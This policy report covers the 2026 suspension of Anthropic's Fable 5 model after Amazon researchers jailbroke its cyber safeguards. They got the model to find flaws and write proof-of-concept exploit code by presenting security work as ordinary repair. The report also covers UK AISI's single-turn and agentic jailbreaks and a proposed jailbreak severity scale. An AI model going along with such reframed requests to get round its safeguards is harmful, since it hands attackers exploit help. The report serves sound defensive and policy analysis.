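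The underlying model was much better at hacking than the models the public could already use. One test in Anthropic's system card for the two models involved turning known crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of software. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on general release, succeeded in 8.8%.

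Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber safeguards on its earlier two-stage classifiers, with a linear probe followed by a language model. If the system blocks a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. On an exploit-writing benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, on average after 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, which is true only as long as the safeguards work.

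After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
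| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The list describes the safeguards after the dispute, so Anthropic may have drawn the lines somewhat differently in June. Finding flaws falls into two of the categories. Anthropic wants to block it when other widely available models would miss the flaw and allow it otherwise, because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them. The right response therefore depends on what other models can do, which keeps changing and can't be determined from the request.

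Anthropic made the safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users noticed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* said the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. Both examples probably reflect the biology and chemistry filters more than the cybersecurity filters.

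### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about another subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up a weakness his staff had found in Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

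Amazon shared its report with officials that night, and at least five other companies called them on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It is unclear what those companies had found. CNAS wrote that several had apparently jailbroken the model themselves, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

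Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the affair, reports Anthropic's statement that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was available 75 minutes after officials asked for him. It adds that the White House had waited overnight before trying to reach him.

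Some retellings, such as TokenFeed's *The government told Anthropic its AI was too powerful*, count the 90 minutes from 5:21 p.m., when a letter from the Commerce Department arrived. The 1 p.m. version is more credible because it comes from someone at the company, and because the letter took effect immediately, with no grace period. If that version is right, Anthropic let the deadline pass, and the letter arrived almost three hours later.

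In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order did not ban use by Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

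The two sides also disagree about whether the government had agreed to the release. According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it. Axios' source close to the company made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken.

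### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, give the fullest accounts of Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Moussouris, who describes it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they openly asked it to look for security problems, but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. With further manual effort, they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

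Anthropic said on 30 June that the model had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams call such code a proof of concept and often use it to understand and fix flaws. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said that these demonstrations were the main worry, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Moussouris's description is compatible with these accounts, since a script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the flaw.

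Anthropic considers the finding a borderline case that fell within the safety margin. But Anthropic itself classifies exploit development as high-risk, so its argument depends on showing that this demonstration added little to what attackers could already do.

Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new in the cases Amazon reported. Moussouris went further and argued that it was not a bypass at all, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

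*The Once and Future Fable 2* objects that a weaker model may recognise a flaw in a snippet it is shown but be unable to search a whole codebase on its own with few false alarms, as Mythos can. Anthropic's comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report, so it does not show what the same technique would have obtained from Fable 5 on harder code. Judging by the Firefox test, the underlying model's advantage on such code is probably large.

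No public evidence shows that the finding depended on a long context or on reasoning. Anthropic and Moussouris both say the researchers changed how they presented the task, and neither describes a long prompt or a manipulated reasoning trace. The system card indicates that Fable 5 always reasons before it answers, so reasoning may have played a part, but the public accounts include no test that varied it. The closest parallel is the reworded requests in OpenAI's 2025 experiments, where more reasoning hardly helped.

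### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's view in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. He said it wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

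A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. On the point about weaker models, one official told Axios that officials did not see other companies' models as national security threats because those models did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, the results Amazon's researchers obtained matter less than the capabilities behind the safeguard they got past, because a technique that yields trivial results on one piece of code might yield serious ones on another.

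Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the administration was also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards would not explain it, because Mythos 5's users already had the capabilities those safeguards block.

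On the evening of the order, Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it any jailbreak, even a narrow one, that led to a harmful result. It had said at the release that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

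Moussouris's support carries some weight. She co-authored the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and when she published her assessment, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. The letter's organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. But Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what Amazon had found.

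Relations between Anthropic and the government were already hostile. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order when it came. In August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's designation unlawful and wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The ruling concerned a different measure by a different department, so it makes the suspicion that the June order was retaliation more plausible but does not prove it.

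### What the system card says about the British jailbreak

Anthropic also said in its 12 June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS noted that, according to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours and extended the attack to multi-turn agent work within days. The system card supports CNAS's summary but adds important limits.

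According to the card, UK AISI took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single-turn questions about attacking computer systems, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model and described the results as interim.

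The card does not call this jailbreak universal. It uses the word only for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and UK AISI's results don't show that this one does. Anthropic's statement was therefore accurate by the company's own definition. The single-turn version might meet CNAS's definition, which requires only that the same added text work across many requests. The card doesn't give the number of questions or the success rate, so there is no way to tell.

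Anthropic's claim on 30 June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor is harder to reconcile with the card. By minor, it meant that they reached only the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous requests. Three weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported "malicious agentic tool-calls", which sounds more serious.

Other tests in the card found the safeguards harder to break.

| Test | Target | Result |
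|---|---|---|
| Public contest, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Private contest, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One strategy that exploited a Firefox flaw, and narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards |

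Most of the outside effort went into attacking a stand-in for Fable 5. Contestants also could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. UK AISI combined manual and automated methods and had help from security experts, so its result is probably a better guide to what a capable attacker could do. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand top experts for several days, but the single-turn jailbreak took hours. However, UK AISI warned against judging Fable 5's robustness relative to other models by how long the jailbreak took.

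All this was in the system card when Fable 5 came out, two days before Jassy spoke to Bessent, so anyone who had read the card would already have known that a jailbreak was possible.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

US export law mostly covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country. The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a certain kind of export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

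The legal grounds Lutnick cited did not fit the order well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of them was a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order restricted people from everywhere. He also relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

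It was also unclear whether Anthropic's customers received an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A company in Texas that gives controlled chip designs to a Brazilian engineer in the next office has, under this rule, exported them to Brazil. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets back an answer, while the model stays on the servers.

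Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates the things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

- **The weights** are the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. Customers never receive them, though, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them.
- **The outputs** might count in some cases, because the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool could qualify.
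- **Access to the running model** is what the order restricted, and it has the least support. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote access.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds problems with the last two theories. The order named the models, not particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help build. As for access, Commerce itself said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

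The government could reply that a rival with access can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

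The deemed-export rule does not cover users abroad, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic had sent something out of the country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that these users gain access to a capability, not possession of the technology. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible on its face but doubted that it extended to remote use. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical and calls the legal backing novel and uncertain.

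On 18 June four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask for the evidence behind the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the notice process that the 2018 law requires, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Representative Sam Liccardo's office published the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

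Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, challenged the order in court on 23 June. It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that its platform depended on the model. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

### The return of the models

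Meanwhile, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost every day. President Trump softened the government's tone on 19 June. He said that he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" after the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies on an approved list. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and he kept the right to change the list or the licence requirements later, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited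 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days and Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19, so both figures are in circulation. Some reports, including *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), rounded the period down to two weeks. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, some outside the United States.

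Fable 5 returned with an additional safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier may do little to stop an attacker who wants only what Amazon's researchers obtained. The classifier would matter more if the same technique worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

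The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which burdens ordinary programmers. Anthropic did not say how many more. In June, Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model less useful for defence. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong about the specific technique, but the increase in false alarms is the kind of damage she expected.

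Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its approval of even the old safeguards would be significant evidence in Anthropic's favour. The only public source for that approval is Anthropic's own statement.

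In the same announcement, Anthropic made several commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
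- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic did not say whether the government had required any of these. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests.

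Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether Commerce can use export law to cut off access to a hosted model.

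## Rating a jailbreak: the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Throughout the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was and had no shared way to measure it. Anthropic outlined a rating system on 30 June, when it announced the model's return, and published a fuller draft in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels, from 0 to 4, and covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak's level depends above all on how much it adds to what attackers can already do. This criterion is the most useful part of the scale, but it also draws the strongest objections.

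### What a success rate leaves out

An attack success rate shows how often a jailbreak works, but not how much an attacker gains when it does. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards. The chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's safeguards were about four times as likely to fail, but these rates don't measure how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

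Ranking jailbreaks by success rate can put them in the wrong order of severity. Suppose one jailbreak always gets a model to explain an attack that any security textbook covers, while another works once in fifty tries but produces a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular browser. The second is more severe, because an attacker who automated it would need only fifty tries on average to get the exploit.

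Struppek and colleagues found that even low-skilled attackers succeeded almost every time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. The safeguards clearly failed, but how much this helps an attacker depends on what the model can do that other available tools can't.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes closer to measuring risk, because it estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It doesn't include how much the attacker would benefit from the jailbreak.

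### The four axes

Under the CJS draft, a rater scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the rater asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | The output is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
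| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets. The other two axes describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

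To score capability gain, the rater compares the jailbroken model with the tools and information attackers already have, including vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and, in the June outline, weaker AI models. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred suspected flaws and only three are real, an attacker still needs the expertise that the jailbreak was supposed to replace to pick out those three.

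Anthropic counts hacking skill under capability gain and skill at prompting language models under ease of weaponization. If a jailbreak took a prompting specialist weeks to reproduce but then yielded exploits that few human hackers could write, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The success rate also affects ease of weaponization, since a technique that needs many retries is harder to use.

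### From four scores to one level

The rater scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, which the draft also calls "informational". Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines an initial level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

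The draft describes the scale as logarithmic "in spirit", which suggests a reason for adding the scores. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities:

log(G × B × W × D) = log G + log B + log W + log D

Here G stands for capability gain, B for breadth, W for ease of weaponization and D for discoverability. If each score is roughly the logarithm of the corresponding quantity, the total is roughly the logarithm of their product. With no capability gain, that product is zero, so the jailbreak poses no added risk, however broad or easy it is. Zero has no logarithm, so that case needs a separate rule, which the stop at zero provides. Anthropic does not derive the scale this way, and raters choose the scores by judgement, so a total is not a precise measurement.

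Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis offset low scores on others. In an invented example, a well-known trick that helps attackers slightly might get 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes, while a closely held technique that gives experts dangerous new abilities might get 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others. Both total 7 and would start at the same level, though few people would consider them equally worrying.

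Raters can correct for this, but only upwards. The initial level is a floor, and judgement may raise the final level above it but never lower it. The draft lists three possible reasons for raising a level:

- A single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix in the near term, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability.
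- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other known ones.

Anthropic also plans to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. None of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak, so attacks could affect the severity level only through the rater's judgement.

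### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

The draft's example involves Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record events. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In the draft's hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model could, so capability gain is high. If a jailbroken model made the same discovery today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and capability gain would be zero.

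A CJS level therefore needs a date, because it can fall as other tools catch up, even if the developer fixes nothing. A low level is also a poor guide to how dangerous the software flaw itself is, since a server still running the old version of Log4j is as exposed as it was in 2021.

The example also shows why raters need discretion. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it found a single vulnerability, but in December 2021 that vulnerability alone would have justified raising the level.

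### Scoring Amazon's finding

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding is CJS-0 because weaker models could produce the same results. The other axes matter only if the capability gain is above zero, and the evidence on all of them is mixed.

| Axis | Reason for a low score | Reason for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models reproduced the reported results | The same technique might reveal flaws that weaker models miss |
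| Breadth | It produced exploit code for only one flaw | It found several flaws, in old and new code |
| Ease of weaponization | The researchers had to do several steps by hand | Anthropic called the jailbreak relatively simple |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately | Other companies reportedly jailbroke the model within days |

The decisive dispute is over what capability gain should measure. In the draft, it is how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which could mean the results the researchers showed or the best results their technique could have produced. Anthropic's comparison used the results in the report, whereas officials worried about the capabilities the safeguard was meant to block.

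Testing the technique on code with flaws that weaker models are known to miss, and counting how many Fable 5 found, could settle this. If Fable 5 found no more than the weaker models, the level would stay at zero. If it found many more, capability gain would be high and the finding would get a level above zero. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest model, but its announcement does not describe such a test.

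The evidence on ease is mixed. Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, described a manual process with several steps, which suggests a low score. But Axios reported that Anthropic officials had told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same. Anthropic used this simplicity as a defence in June, but on the CJS scale it raises the score for ease and probably for discoverability. A simple jailbreak is harmless only if its capability gain is zero.

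Discoverability probably changed within days. At first Amazon shared its report only with Anthropic and officials, which would justify a score of zero. But by 13 June Moussouris was describing the general technique in public. Anthropic announced the classifier that now blocks it more than two weeks later.

Moussouris had also argued that Anthropic could not fix the behaviour without making the model less useful. Under the draft, raters have reason to raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix. It is unclear whether they may do so after the scoring has stopped at zero.

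### The CNAS axes and the question of depth

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's outline, for the government to use when it assesses a jailbreak.

- **Universality** is the range of requests that the jailbreak works on, from a single prompt to many prompts in several fields.
- **Depth** is whether it works in a single-turn conversation, a multi-turn conversation or long work by an agent.
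- **Unlocks** is the danger of what it obtains, from minor or already available capabilities to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

Three of these overlap with CJS. Universality resembles breadth, but it extends beyond cybersecurity, so CNAS could rate a jailbreak that also unblocked questions about biological weapons. Unlocks resembles capability gain. Diffusion covers discoverability and some of what CJS calls ease of weaponization.

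CJS has no separate score for depth. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 shows why one could be useful. At first it unblocked only single answers, but within days it unblocked some multi-step work by an agent. This made it deeper on the CNAS axis, though it did not reach the deepest grade.

A CJS rater could include some of this under capability gain, because a completed attack helps an attacker more than advice does, and some under ease of weaponization, because an agent does more of the work. But two raters might divide it differently, or one might count it twice. A separate score would make the change visible. It would matter most for the newest models, whose main advantage over existing tools may be that they can work on an attack for hours without help.

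CNAS gives no numbers and no way to combine its four axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was overall.

### Software flaws and learned weaknesses

Anthropic compares its proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way to rate software flaws, which gives scores from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions. Five concern how an attack works, such as whether it works over a network and whether the attacker needs an account. The other three concern damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data can be altered) and availability. Atlassian's *Severity Levels for Security Issues* gives the usual bands, in which 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium.

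CVSS also gives a score of 0 to a flaw that does no damage, however easy it is to exploit. But none of its eight questions is about what attackers could already do. Log4Shell therefore still has the 10 it got in 2021, while a jailbreak that finds it has dropped to CJS-0.

Security teams rarely rely on CVSS alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also compares the CJS proposal with EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC, a decision tree that recommends an action. CJS combines severity and likelihood in one number, because its ease and discoverability factors mainly reflect how soon an attack might come. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its CJS level without changing its effects.

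The bigger difference is that a jailbreak is usually harder to fix once it has been rated. A software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code. Developers can correct those lines, check that the attack no longer works and tell users which version is safe. A model's safeguards depend on a learned boundary, so there is no faulty line to correct. Developers can train the model or a classifier on the new attack, but a reworded version may still get through, and stricter safeguards block more innocent requests. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

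One advantage of hosted models is that the developer can update their defences for every user at once. Anthropic can do this with Fable 5's classifier, whereas the Log4j fix had to reach each organisation that ran the software. Open-weight models are harder to defend than either, because the weakness is learned, as in hosted models, and the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

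### Who does the scoring

Developers have an interest in low scores for jailbreaks of their own models. In Amazon's case, Anthropic chose the weaker models, ran the comparison and announced the result. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI's leader Adam Gleave and his co-authors, describes a wider pattern in which developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, so Gleave knows the process well, but groups like his would also benefit if outsiders had a larger role.

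The rule against lowering a level protects less than it seems to, because it applies only after the rater has scored the axes. A developer who wants a low rating can score capability gain as zero, which ends the scoring.

Self-scoring is normal in software, however. Atlassian says it bases the severity levels in its security advisories on "self-calculated" CVSS scores. This works reasonably well because other people can check the scores. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) records one such check, of 22 flaws scored by HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems. NIST, the US standards agency, agreed with 140 of the 176 individual answers, or 79.5%. For one flaw, HackerOne had rated the damage to confidentiality and integrity as low. NIST changed both ratings to high because the description mentioned nothing that would limit the damage, and this moved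 the flaw from medium to high severity.

The CJS draft describes no comparable check, and one would be harder to carry out because a second rater would need to know the technique. Keeping a technique secret lowers its discoverability score and probably makes people safer, but it also prevents outsiders from verifying the rest of the rating.

Someone also has to settle disagreements between raters. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. That would give the government its own evidence on capability gain. But a government arbiter would have interests too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June order, so Anthropic might not have accepted its verdict as neutral.

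*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities. They would have six months to do so. Independent examiners with inside access would then verify each company's safeguards. Because the scale would rate models rather than jailbreaks, it would help decide how strong a model's safeguards should be but not how serious a particular jailbreak was.

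Industry has moved faster than government. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a statement apparently from Amazon's cloud business, welcomed Anthropic's "first structure for issue severity and response". This support is notable because Amazon's researchers started the dispute, but welcoming the scale does not commit Amazon to using it.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match the CJS axes, so the proposal probably grew out of the same work, but it is unclear whether it replaces the July draft. A shared system would make ratings easier to compare across companies. It would not by itself provide a neutral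 arbiter, because the Forum represents the developers whose models the system would rate.

### A baseline that moves

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools can also excuse a weakness that all leading models share. If attackers could get the same help from any of them, each developer could cite the others and score its own jailbreak at zero.

The draft does not specify whether another model counts as an existing tool if an attacker would have to jailbreak that one too. If such models count, a technique that works equally well on ten equally capable models would rate CJS-0 on all ten, because each model would serve as a baseline for the others. Counting only what models do without a jailbreak would avoid this absurd result, but it would also ignore real alternatives such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose safeguards almost anyone can get past.

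0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide of a programme that pays for jailbreak reports, takes the opposite approach and scores a technique higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, the more models and vendors it affects. 0DIN also considers how easily the technique adapts to other subjects and how dangerous the output is. A technique that breaks every leading model would therefore score well on one of 0DIN's main criteria but might score nothing on the CJS scale.

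The two systems are useful for different decisions. Capability gain is the better guide to whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawal achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another. But when a technique affects ten companies, all ten need to respond, and scoring each of their models zero for capability gain would hide that. A developer could report both scores.

Letting the baseline move also makes sense because an advanced capability today may become common defensive practice later, as the Frontier Model Forum (2026) points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. Defenders can use the same capability to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. With a fixed baseline, raters would keep treating such work as dangerous long after it had become routine. Choosing the right baseline is harder. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (Frontier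 Model Forum, 2025) called this an open question that might benefit from common industry practices. At a minimum, raters could publish the date of each rating and the tools they used for comparison.

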